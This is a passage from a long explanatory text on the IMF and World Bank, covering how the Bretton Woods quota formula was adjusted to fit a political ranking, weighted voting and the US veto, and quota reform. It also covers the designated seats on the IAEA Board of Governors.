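| United States | about 2,900 | 2,900 | — | — | 2,750 |
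| Britain | about half the American quota | 1,300 | — | — | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | just under Britain | 763 | 900 | 763 | 1,200 |
| China | somewhat under the Soviet Union | 350 | 600 | 350 | 550 |
| France | no instruction | 700–800, left off the list | 500 | 620 | 450 |
| India | no instruction | just over 350, with Burma | 300 | — | 400 |
| All members | about 10,000 | 10,100 | — | — | 8,800 |

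The unofficial list, reportedly from someone in the Treasury, circulated early in the conference. It returned China and the Soviet Union to their formula figures and ranked France ahead of China. Mikesell does not remember seeing it and thinks White had not approved it.

The final Soviet quota is much closer to White's request of April 1943 than to any figure the formula produced. Between the calculation and the Final Act, the Soviet share of all quotas rose from 7.6% to 13.6% and China's from 3.5% to 6.3%. Negotiation accounts for some of these increases. The Treasury used the formula's results as a starting list and changed them where they conflicted with the political ranking.

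### The Quota Committee

Foreign officials had asked throughout 1943 how the quotas would be set. The American draft of July 1943 named the relevant factors but not their weights. It also required four-fifths of the votes for any change in the formula, which would have given the United States a veto. American officials discussed the formula with the British that September but kept it from most other governments.

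At Bretton Woods, a committee of fifteen countries considered the quotas. Its chairman was Fred Vinson, an American official, and Mikesell was its technical adviser. White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula, although copies were already circulating at the conference. Vinson handed out a list of quotas as a basis for discussion. More than half the delegates present objected to their own countries' quotas, and several demanded to know how the Americans had calculated them. Vinson, who did not know the history well, asked Mikesell to explain.

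Mikesell talked for twenty minutes about the factors behind the quotas, trying to make the process sound "as scientific as possible", but left out the formula. A long silence followed. Then Louis Rasminsky of Canada said he was satisfied with the explanation and moved that the committee accept the list. He had discussed the quotas with the Americans beforehand and agreed to support them.

During a recess, Mikesell showed several delegates the income and trade data he had used for their countries. A few had more recent figures, so he recalculated their quotas, cleared the new numbers with Vinson and changed the list. The larger countries took their complaints to White or to the British. The formula therefore did affect the quotas of smaller members, which could gain a little by correcting their statistics.

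The committee approved its report unanimously, though five of its members expressed reservations. The final record kept those of Australia, France, India and Iran. *The Bretton Woods Proposals* (Crawford 1945), a pamphlet for the US Chamber of Commerce, names the same four countries as objecting to their own quotas, which supports Mikesell's account on this point. But more than four countries were probably dissatisfied. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, had asked the conference to combine particular objections into one general statement that no government was yet committed, and fewer delegations recorded reservations as a result.

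The angriest protest came from Pierre Mendès-France, head of the French delegation and later prime minister. He stopped Mikesell and asked how France could have a smaller quota than China and only a third of Britain's. Mikesell showed him the French data but withheld the formula. When the argument grew loud, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau came over and told Mendès-France that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. Mendès-France was furious, and Morgenthau calmed him by offering a private meeting with the American delegation. The French quota stayed at $450 million, $50 million less than in the Treasury's January list.

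Mikesell believes that Mendès-France took the figure as a deliberate insult. Mendès-France represented Charles de Gaulle's provisional government, which Roosevelt disliked and the Allies had not yet recognised.

Some countries, such as South Africa and Venezuela, wanted smaller quotas. They had large reserves, and members had to pay part of their contribution in gold, so a large quota would have cost them more. The Soviet Union wanted a $1.2 billion quota in the Fund, which would determine how much it could borrow, but would subscribe only $900 million to the World Bank. The Americans raised their own subscription to the Bank from $2.75 billion to $3.175 billion, largely to cover the gap. At the closing session Morgenthau announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to subscribe $1.2 billion to the Bank after all.

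### The case for a negotiated ranking

American officials had a reason unrelated to national income for favouring the Soviet Union and China. The conference opened less than four weeks after the Normandy landings. *Bretton Woods* (Mandeng, 2024) quotes minutes of the American delegation's discussions from 1 to 3 July, which survive in Morgenthau's diaries. They record the view that Russia was necessary to winning the war and so was worth a much larger quota than it would otherwise deserve. They also record that trade alone could not justify giving China more than India, but "if we are going to beat Japan we have got to keep China happy". The minutes include a prediction that Russia and China would have more influence than India or France after the war.

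It was reasonable in July 1944 to want the quotas to match a chosen ranking, and the minutes record this aim openly. But the quotas outlasted the wartime alliance. The Soviet Union signed the Final Act and never joined the Fund. Within a few years, a government that controlled little more than Taiwan held China's large quota.

Arguably, no neutral formula was available, because a country's ability to pay, its need to borrow and its political weight are different things. IMF staff wrote in 2001 that it is hard to find one set of variables that balances all the functions of a quota. Mikesell's answer is that the Fund could have given each country three quotas instead of one, with borrowing based on trade, contributions based on reserves, and votes based on economic and political importance. The Americans could then have openly rewarded China with votes, instead of having to defend the ranking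 as though it were an economic measurement.

Keeping the formula secret is harder to defend than the bargaining. Shortly before the conference, White wrote to Morgenthau that the American advisers considered the quotas fundamentally an objective matter, and that he planned to follow the formula except for a reserve for countries it plainly shortchanged. At Bretton Woods he played down the formula but still insisted on a scientific procedure. Vinson told the conference that the formula had to be discarded because no single base period could be fair to every country. Mikesell finds these statements impossible to reconcile, and he thinks publishing the formula would have produced better national data and less mistrust.

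The published transcripts qualify Mikesell's picture of a conference with little open debate. Kurt Schuler, a Treasury economist, found them in the department's archives, and they appeared in 2012. *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* (de Larosière and Hanke 2013), a preface to them, describes requests for larger quotas from poorer countries that delegates actively debated and then voted down. Mikesell says that no bargaining took place in the committee's formal sessions. Both accounts can be true, since delegates could argue in public while the figures that changed most were settled in private.

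Mikesell drew on his own notes for the memoir, but he warns that the records of the debates are sketchy and that much of the story depends on participants' memories. There is only his word for his conversations with White and Mendès-France. He wrongly says that China's final quota went back up to $600 million. The Fund's Articles list $550 million, and $600 million was China's subscription to the Bank. He also places White's death a few weeks after April 1947, although White lived until August 1948. The IMF's staff paper also says that the weights in the formula reflected "preconceived notions" about the relative size of members' economies, but it cites Mikesell, so it is not independent confirmation of his story.

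The central claim is better supported. The formula and some of the quotas appear in the Treasury memorandum of June 1943, and the minutes in Morgenthau's diaries show American officials openly weighing quotas against military needs. Mikesell's account is also more credible because it reflects poorly on him.

### The formula's descendants

The Fund kept Mikesell's formula but modified it in 1962–63. The staff halved the weights on income, reserves and imports, and changed the measure of export variation so that steady growth no longer counted as instability. They also added four variants with more weight on trade and variability, to raise the quotas of small countries that exported raw materials. Part of the purpose was to restore a "reasonable" relationship between calculated quotas and the quotas that most other members already had, so the staff were adjusting a formula to fit an existing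 distribution, as in 1943.

By 1983 the Fund had replaced national income with gross domestic product (GDP), a similar measure of a country's output, and was using five formulas. A country's calculated quota was either the result of the old Bretton Woods formula or the average of the two lowest results from the other four, whichever was higher.

In 2000, an independent panel under the Harvard economist Richard Cooper proposed a much simpler formula that used only GDP and the variability of a country's foreign receipts and capital flows. The IMF staff calculated that most members would consider the resulting distribution unacceptable, and several directors worried that it would concentrate quotas among the largest industrial countries. The next year, the staff began their own exploratory work with weights that reproduced the actual shares of broad groups of countries, and called this assumption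 neutral. The formula the Fund adopted in 2008 gives half its weight to GDP and the rest to trade and financial openness, variability and reserves, so it keeps Mikesell's main ingredients.

These formulas have had only a modest effect on actual quotas. The Fund's Board has usually distributed most of any general increase in proportion to existing quotas, which does not change members' shares, and has used the formula to distribute the rest. In the review that took effect in 1999, three-quarters of the increase was distributed in proportion to existing quotas. A country that started with a generous quota in 1944 therefore kept much of its advantage unless other members bargained it away.

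Governments continued to settle the highest ranks by agreement. In the review of the late 1960s, members of the Group of Ten, a club of industrial countries, agreed how to divide quotas among themselves, and Britain accepted a smaller share. In the review that concluded in 1990, Japan's quota rose to match that of newly reunited Germany, and Britain and France agreed to equal quotas. Mikesell thought Mendès-France would have felt vindicated.

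## How weighted voting works in the IMF and the World Bank

The quarrel at Bretton Woods over the French and Chinese quotas was about votes as well as prestige. Under the Fund's first Articles, every member had 250 basic votes, plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. The World Bank also gave each member 250 votes, plus one for each $100,000 share of the Bank's capital it held.

Under the quotas in the Final Act, the United States had 27,500 votes for its $2.75 billion quota and 250 basic votes, or 27,750 in all. The 44 countries together had 99,000 votes, of which 88,000 came from quotas and 11,000 were basic votes, so the American share was 28.0%, compared with 5.8% for China and 4.8% for France. When the Soviet Union did not join, the total fell by 12,250 votes and the American share rose to about 32%.

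Basic votes mattered most to the smallest members. Liberia's quota of $500,000 was worth five votes, so nearly all of its 255 votes were basic. The American quota was 5,500 times as large as Liberia's, but the United States had only 109 times as many votes.

### Present votes and the 85% rule

IMF members still get one vote for each 100,000 units of quota, now counted in special drawing rights (SDRs). The SDR is the Fund's own unit, and its value follows a basket of major currencies. Each member also gets an equal number of basic votes, currently about 1,450. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, or 0.09% of the total (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). About a third of its votes are basic votes. At the World Bank, each share still carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55% of the total (World Bank, *IBRD Voting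 Power*).

The table gives current shares in per cent. The Bank column covers the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the original World Bank, and uses data for 16 April 2026 from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. The Fund column is based on current quotas.

| Member | IMF | World Bank (IBRD) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 15.98 |
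| Japan | 6.14 | 6.88 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.09 |
| France | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| United Kingdom | 4.03 | 3.75 |
| India | 2.63 | 2.95 |
| Ethiopia | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The International Development Association, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, allocates its votes separately. The United States held 9.56% of them at the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *Voting Power of Member Countries*.

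Without the United States, the other members can muster only 83.51% of the votes at the Fund and 84.02% at the IBRD, so neither group can reach 85%. The main Fund decisions that need 85% are:

- changing quotas;
- creating or cancelling SDRs;
- amending the Articles;
- selling the Fund's gold;
- changing the number of elected executive directors;
- expelling a member.

The 85% is a share of all votes, including those not cast, so the United States can block a reform by not voting. In the Security Council, by contrast, a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass.

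Groups of members can also block these decisions. The 27 countries of the European Union hold about a quarter of the Fund's votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.1%, just short of the share needed to block, but Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates have since joined their BRICS group and raised its total to about 16.8%.

The 85% rule gives the United States a veto that protects its position in both institutions, but the rule does not cover lending. The Fund's Executive Board can approve a loan by a simple majority of the votes cast. At the Bank, amending the Articles takes 85% but approving a project takes only 50%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, a briefing for the US Congress. In December 2019 the Bank adopted a plan to lend China between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year, although the American Treasury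 Secretary objected.

### How basic votes lost their value

Each member's basic votes stayed at 250 for more than sixty years, while governments repeatedly raised quotas to keep up with prices and trade. By 2006 the Fund had 184 members, whose quotas of about SDR 213 billion gave them some 2.13 million votes, compared with 46,000 basic votes. Basic votes had fallen from 11% of the total on the 1944 figures to 2%, although membership had quadrupled.

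No government had to propose reducing the share of basic votes. A seemingly neutral tenfold increase in every member's quota, for example, would take a country with a $5 million quota from 300 votes to 750, two and a half times as many. The United States, starting from its 1944 quota, would go from 27,750 to 275,250, almost ten times as many. *The Governance* (2024), a paper from the G-24 group of developing countries whose figures predate the next reform, names the shrinking of basic votes as one cause of the skewed balance between industrial and developing countries.

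The Fund's Board endorsed a remedy on 28 March 2008 that tripled basic votes to 750 per member. The package also included a new quota formula, extra quotas for under-represented members and more staff for the two directors who represented African countries (IMF 2008). The change took effect in 2011 and set basic votes at about 5.5% of the total, half their original share. Its more lasting benefit is that basic votes now rise in step with quotas, so general quota increases no longer dilute them. The Bank made a similar change in 2010.

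### Directors, constituencies and consensus

Each member appoints a governor to the Fund, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors normally meet once a year. The Executive Board's 25 directors run daily business and meet several times a week, with the Managing Director as chair.

The five IMF members with the largest quotas kept the right to appoint their own directors until January 2016. In April 2015 they were the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2015). Members now elect all the directors, but this made little difference to the United States, which has enough votes to elect one alone. The World Bank's largest shareholders still appoint theirs.

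Most members share a director with other countries in a group called a constituency. In 2020 eight directors at the Fund each represented a single country, while two represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), a British campaign group. The region gained a third director in November 2024.

A director must cast all of a constituency's votes as a block. Canada shares a constituency with Ireland and ten Caribbean states. On current quotas, Canada has about 66% of the group's votes and Ireland 21%. If the group decided by majority vote, Canada would always win, so the Banzhaf index would give it 100% of the voting power and Ireland none. Ireland's votes would add weight to the director's vote but never affect which way it went. In practice, members consult one another and some constituencies rotate the director's post, so small members can have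 influence that the index does not measure.

The Board rarely holds formal votes. The chair normally looks for the "sense of the meeting", a position supported by directors with enough votes to carry the question, though any director can demand a count. Directors have reasons to prefer consensus, since they meet the same colleagues several times a week and an open split over a loan could unsettle the borrower's creditors. But consensus does not make directors equal, because everyone in the room knows how a count would go. Managers also have little reason to bring forward a proposal that the largest shareholders have said they will oppose. The record of Board votes therefore understates the influence of the large members, just as veto counts do in the Security Council.

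### Quota reform and the US Congress

In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a package that doubled total quotas, from SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion, and moved more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The package also ended the right to appoint directors. That change required an amendment, which needed American acceptance, and the US government could not accept it without an act of Congress.

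The United States gave up very little under the package. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained to Congress that total American financial commitments would not rise, because the money for the larger quota would come from a supplementary credit line, the New Arrangements to Borrow. The American voting share would fall slightly and the veto would remain. Congress nevertheless waited until December 2015 to approve the package, which took effect on 26 January 2016. Congress also demanded that the Fund end an exemption introduced for Greece in 2010, which allowed very large loans to countries whose ability to repay was in doubt if a default might harm other economies. The Fund ended it that January.

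The American share of IMF votes fell from 16.74% in April 2015 to 16.53% two years later, while China's rose from 3.81% to 6.09%, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). For five years, China and the other gainers had gone without votes that nearly every government had agreed to give them, while the United States, which stood to lose about a fifth of a percentage point, held up the change.

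The sixteenth general review of quotas, which the governors concluded in December 2023, raises every member's quota by 50%, so voting shares do not change. Under the old rule, which gave each member 250 basic votes, even an equal increase would have cut small members' share of the votes.

A proportional increase also suits the United States because it preserves the country's veto. If the other members raised their quotas by about 12% and the United States did not, its share of the votes would fall to 15% and it would lose the veto.

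The quota increase has still not taken effect because members with 85% of quotas must consent to it. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). The United States has about 17.4% of quotas, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it. As of April 2026, it had not ratified the increase (Bretton Woods Project, 2026), though Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva said that month that she was optimistic about Congress (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, 2026). On 8 May, the Board extended the deadline for consent again, to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

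The next chance to change members' shares is the seventeenth review, due by the end of 2028. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect other members to regard the result as illegitimate if the formula and the shares stay as they are, and name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as an obstacle. So far members have agreed on the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April. These commit them to a new quota formula and to shares that better reflect their places in the world economy. The principles also rule out "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review, and they contain no figures or timetable.

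China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a timetable and an early agreement on the formula at the October 2026 meeting of the Fund's steering committee in Bangkok, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. The committee again urged members to finish approving the sixteenth review, six months after its chair had asked for approvals "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026).

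At the Bank, a capital increase agreed in 2018 raised China's share from about 4.5% to 5.7%. The United States supported it after the Bank agreed to charge better-off borrowers, including China, more for loans. Under principles that members adopted at Lima in 2015, the Bank reviews its shareholding every five years. The 2020 review left the shares unchanged. Another was due in 2025, but in April 2026 the shares were still close to those planned in the 2018 agreement.

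### An American at the Bank, a European at the Fund

Every president of the World Bank has been American, and every Managing Director of the Fund has been European. The Articles do not require this and leave both choices to the executive directors. By convention, the United States supports the European candidate at the Fund, and European countries support the American candidate at the Bank. Neither side has a majority alone at either institution, but the United States, Britain and the European Union countries together hold about 46% of the Fund's votes, so they need little help to elect their candidate there.

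Governments can still disagree about individual candidates under the convention. In 2000 the Clinton administration rejected Germany's candidate for the Fund, Caio Koch-Weser, and the Europeans replaced him with another German, Horst Köhler. The Bank first had rival candidates in 2012, when Nigeria's finance minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, stood against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, and lost.

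The Diriyah principles call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" choice of Managing Director. Ekeghe (2026), in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process*, reports that some analysts consider this a breakthrough because it gives later challengers an agreed text to cite. But leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised an open, transparent and merit-based process at their London summit in April 2009, and both Managing Directors chosen since then have been European. The principles also do not change how votes are distributed or cover the selection of the World Bank's president.

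### Do loans follow American interests?

Dreher and Jensen's *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007) examined 206 letters of intent, which set out borrowers' promises to the Fund, from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly faced fewer conditions, especially before elections. American influence may not be the only reason, because governments that side with Washington may also run the kind of economic policy the Fund likes. The study controls for economic circumstances, but this does not fully rule out that explanation.

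Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a better test in the elected seats on the Security Council. Countries win these two-year seats largely through regional turn-taking, which has little to do with their need for money, and their votes matter more to the great powers while they serve. Their paper *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) compared up to 314 Fund programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions. Their study of the Bank, *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that Council members received more projects, though not larger loans.

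This is good evidence that politics affects lending, but weaker evidence about the United States in particular, since Japan, Germany and other large shareholders also care about votes in the Council. The number of conditions is also a poor measure of how harsh each one is. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* also reports several studies in which American allies tend to secure more favourable programmes. Since the United States cannot veto a loan, any such influence must work through other members' support, informal contact with staff, and the knowledge that the institutions will need American consent for their next funding increase.

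### Creditors and borrowers

Creditor governments defend weighted voting as prudent. A lender controlled by its borrowers would be tempted to lend too much on easy terms, and the countries supplying the money would stop supplying it. The IBRD has a further reason to keep its rich shareholders content. It raises most of its funds by selling bonds, and buyers trust those bonds partly because these governments have promised more capital if the Bank needs it. The creditors can also argue that giving each state one vote would let countries that supply a tiny fraction of the Fund's resources decide how to use the rest.

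Borrowers reply that a quota is not a gift. The Fund pays interest on most of the money it uses, and members count their position in the Fund among their reserves. Borrowers' charges have long covered much of the Fund's running costs. Borrowers must also meet the conditions attached to loans, while the richest members seldom need one. *The Governance* calls weighted voting a departure from the traditional practice of international organisations, and argues that the Fund is less able to act as a cooperative when voting shares lag behind changes in the world economy.

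Prudence is a good reason to give creditors a large say, and most borrowers accept some weighting, but prudence does much less to justify the present distribution of votes. If members earn votes by contributing, a member that offers to contribute more should receive more votes. China and other emerging economies have lent the Fund large sums outside their quotas since 2009, but those loans carry no votes. China needs a larger share of quotas to gain votes for such money, and it cannot get one unless the United States agrees.

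## IAEA board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology

Each of the 35 members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has one vote, regardless of how much money it contributes. The privilege created at the founding is a board seat that does not require election.

The seat is valuable because the Board runs most of the agency's business. It approves the agreements under which IAEA inspectors enter a country, judges whether the country is keeping to them, and reports violations directly to the UN Security Council. It also prepares the budget, which the General Conference of all members can send back with comments but cannot alter. Fischer points out in *History of the IAEA* that most UN agencies leave final decisions to the full membership instead.

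### Who applies the test

Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates ten states as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that also covers their output of source materials, chiefly natural uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board also designates the most advanced member in any area that has none of the ten. This currently makes thirteen designated seats, whose holders can be redesignated every year without limit. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, and they cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat.

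The Statute contains no definition of advancement, and no outside body reviews the Board's choice, in which the thirteen themselves have a vote.

### The drafters' seats

The draft that the United States and seven other countries circulated in 1955 had a Board of sixteen members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to states elected by the General Conference. According to Fischer, the draft named the eight states that would share the second five seats, partly because some uranium statistics were still secret and partly to reach an acceptable political balance. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", and Burma feared a monopoly.

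Twelve states revised the draft in Washington in 1956: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, whose delegate warned of a colonial situation in the atomic age, also proposed the formula that settled the argument. Five seats would go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and one to the leading state in each of the five areas that those states did not cover.

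The formula named no countries, but the drafters knew which ones it would seat. Fischer lists the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada as the expected top five, with Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia taking the area seats. So nine of the twelve drafters could expect permanent places. The other three, Belgium, Portugal and Czechoslovakia, would each serve every other year as uranium producers. Harry Dexter White also knew the ranking he wanted before Mikesell produced a formula for the IMF quotas. The IAEA's criterion was easier to defend, because the five leading states really were ahead of the rest. It also gave India and Brazil seats they probably would not have won under a purely global ranking.

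When 86 states met in New York that September to approve the Statute, the twelve defended their "delicate balance". The Philippines wanted to make the seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance elected, but did not press for a vote. Liberia asked for Africa and the Middle East to be separate areas, and lost. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for the combined area. Mexico said that Latin America would then make a similar demand, and the proposal failed. A South African delegate later recalled that the vote had been tied. The approved Statute did not require the proof of superiority that Egypt had asked for.

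A Preparatory Commission, on which the twelve drafters sat with six other states, made the first designations. Mayhew gives the resulting Board of 23.

| Route to the Board in 1957 | Members |
|---|---|
| Five most advanced in the world | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in the remaining areas | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Other producers of source materials | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
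| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

Belgium was the only one of the twelve drafters without a seat, and it was due to take over Portugal's.

### How the Board grew

African and Middle Eastern governments believed they had an informal promise of a second elected seat. Morocco stood for it in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats and guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East and three to Latin America. The Soviet Union had wanted a Board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. At the same session, the Conference again failed to elect an African state. Britain then proposed inviting two African countries to attend without a vote, and Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some Board members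 called this second-class membership.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty led to the next enlargement, because it would make most of the world subject to IAEA inspections. A committee considered eight competing plans in 1969 and 1970. An American delegate acknowledged there that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan argued that only nuclear-weapon states had a claim to permanent seats, but found little support. The amendment approved in 1970, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions, raised the number of members designated as the most advanced worldwide from five to nine and abolished the seats for uranium producers and suppliers of assistance. It also added ten elected seats and made Africa a separate area. West Germany and Italy joined the designated members, despite Soviet-bloc complaints that Western Europe was getting too many permanent seats.

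China joined the agency in 1984, and the Board recommended a tenth seat for the most advanced states "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its place that year, although the amendment did not come into force for about five more years. By then a request for more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia had been on the agenda since 1977. When the request was first made, Africa had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but 15% of the Board's seats. The United States argued that technological advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found a new definition of equitable geographical distribution. A plausible reason for the different treatment is that without a tenth seat China would have displaced one of the nine incumbents, whereas denying Africa more seats took no seat from them.

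In 1999 the General Conference finally approved a larger Board. The table shows how each change affected the balance between designated and elected members.

| Board | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Since China joined in 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

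The first two enlargements weakened the designated members as a group, but the 1999 amendment would strengthen them, since five of its eight new seats are designated. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members, a threshold that rose from 96 states in 2007 to 120 in 2025 as new states joined. By 2025, 68 states had accepted, only eight of them since 2017, so at this pace the amendment will never take effect.

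### States without an area

The 1999 amendment also cannot take effect until the Board adopts a list placing every member in one of the eight areas and 90% of those voting at the General Conference confirm it. No such list exists. The existing groups are not obliged to admit any state, and a state outside all of them cannot stand for election.

Israel is the hardest state to place. JTA's contemporary news report *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization* describes how Israel's delegate protested when the first elections put the country in the same area as its Arab neighbours, arguing that a governor from an Arab state would never represent Israel's interests. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that kept Israel out of the Middle East and South Asia area until there was a comprehensive peace. Mayhew asked several governments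 whether a draft list existed. Some answered that the mere existence of one would be too sensitive, and others that there were several.

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about thirty years trying to join a regional group, even though uranium production is part of the Article VI test. Before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would stand for a Far East seat against the Philippines. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan. Twelve members still belonged to no area in September 2026, and most of them had not accepted the amendment that would assign them to one.

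### Who counts as most advanced

South Africa, as the most advanced state in its area, had a designated seat from the beginning. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review that designation. The resolution, printed in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), condemned apartheid, rejected the regime's claim to represent Africa and noted that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. It did not claim that another African state was more advanced. South Africa replied in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could lawfully consider only technology, uranium production and location.

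The Board designated Egypt in June 1977, formally as the most advanced member in Africa, but South Africa was more advanced. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984), South Africa had run a research reactor since 1965 and a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1971, and by the early 1980s it was producing about 6,000 tonnes of uranium a year. Egypt had one small research reactor. The members had strong reasons to remove the apartheid government, but South Africa's reading of Article VI was correct. The Board could override the criterion because nobody outside the Board could enforce it. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, after apartheid ended.

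Several governments proposed replacing the Board's judgement with measurable criteria. In 1969 Belgium proposed counting installed nuclear power capacity and fuel-cycle activity. In 1982 Spain suggested giving the seats to the states with the greatest generating capacity, based on figures verified by the agency. A working group in 1988 tried six ways of dividing the Board, including by population, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was adequate.

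In 1995 the Philippines submitted thirteen criteria and said that the ability to make nuclear weapons should not count, because the IAEA deals with peaceful uses. The committee could not agree on these or on a Belgian alternative. It decided to keep designating members in alphabetical order, at least for the time being, as the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) records. The Board has not publicly distinguished between its global and regional choices since 1957, so outsiders cannot see how it ranks states.

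An expert group then spent two years on the problem. Its list, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has dozens of indicators under seven headings, from reactors and fuel production to safety, research and international collaboration. Some indicators, such as the number of power reactors, can be counted, but others, such as a state's commitment to nuclear disarmament, would be difficult to measure. Members disagreed about whether to include financial contributions and non-proliferation. They also could not agree on weights, which would have decided the ranking and might have shown that some incumbents no longer qualified. The Board's chairman proposed using the list as a guideline without weights, as part of a package with a larger Board and a list of areas. The package collapsed, and the Board has never adopted any measure of advancement.

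The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists all 35 members of the 2023–24 Board and identifies those elected in 2022 and 2023. The other thirteen, the designated members, were Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fifty years earlier the designated members were the same, except that Brazil and Italy had seats instead of Argentina and Finland, and China had no designated seat.

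South Korea operates more than twenty power reactors and also exports reactors, and Ukraine has fifteen, but both had to stand for election. In 1995 five delegations supported adding two designated seats for them, but the seats were not added. Finland has five reactors, and turn-taking among Western European states probably explains its seat better than any global ranking does. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, though it still enriches uranium.

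Egypt may soon test the criterion again. Santswere warned in *South Africa risks losing its strategic nuclear leading role* that South Africa could lose its seat because of Egypt's planned 4,800-megawatt power station. South Africa's only nuclear power station has less than half that capacity.

### A weaker privilege than the veto

Unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, a designated member of the IAEA Board cannot block a decision alone. It can also lose its seat without its consent, because designation needs only a majority of the Board. The privilege is therefore not entrenched by the definition used for the other institutions. The thirteen designated members together hold more than a third of the votes, enough to block the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. But a group that includes the United States, Russia and China seldom votes together.

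In practice the seats have been durable. When Fischer wrote in the 1990s, every state that had expected a continuous place in 1956 still had one, apart from an interruption for South Africa. The South African Government's *South Africa's ambassador in Vienna elected as Chair of the IAEA Board* (2016) calls the country one of the Board's permanent members, although it has to be designated again each year. Majorities have rarely been willing to remove an incumbent, partly because other incumbents would have to consider whether they might be next.

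During drafting, the Soviet Union obtained a rule that the IAEA must bring questions of international security to the Security Council, where, as Fischer notes, Moscow could use its veto. All five permanent members also hold designated seats on the Board, so they take part in its finding against a state and can then block the Council's response.

### Did supply and expertise justify the seats?

Belgium argued that there would be no agency without the uranium producers, assuming that the IAEA would become a major channel for nuclear material. It never did, because buyers found it simpler to deal directly with manufacturers, and the agency's own supply projects were few and mostly small. Belgium's uranium had come from the Congo, which became independent in 1960, but Belgium kept its alternating place until the members abolished the producers' seats in 1973. The abolition counts in the system's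 favour, because it ended a privilege based on supply once supply no longer mattered much.

Expertise is a better argument, because a Board that judges whether a country is hiding nuclear material needs members who understand reactors and enrichment. But the agency's staff carry out the inspections and technical analysis, and elected members such as South Korea have expertise too. The argument is also weaker because the Board has never tested its designated members for expertise.

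In 1969 Italy and India instead defended the original Statute by arguing that the agency needed the most advanced states to take part directly and continuously. Inspections fall mainly on countries with nuclear industries, and those countries would be less willing to accept them from a Board on which they rarely sat. This is a good reason to give continuous seats to states with large nuclear programmes, but it applies to South Korea and Ukraine at least as well as to Finland.

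## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status

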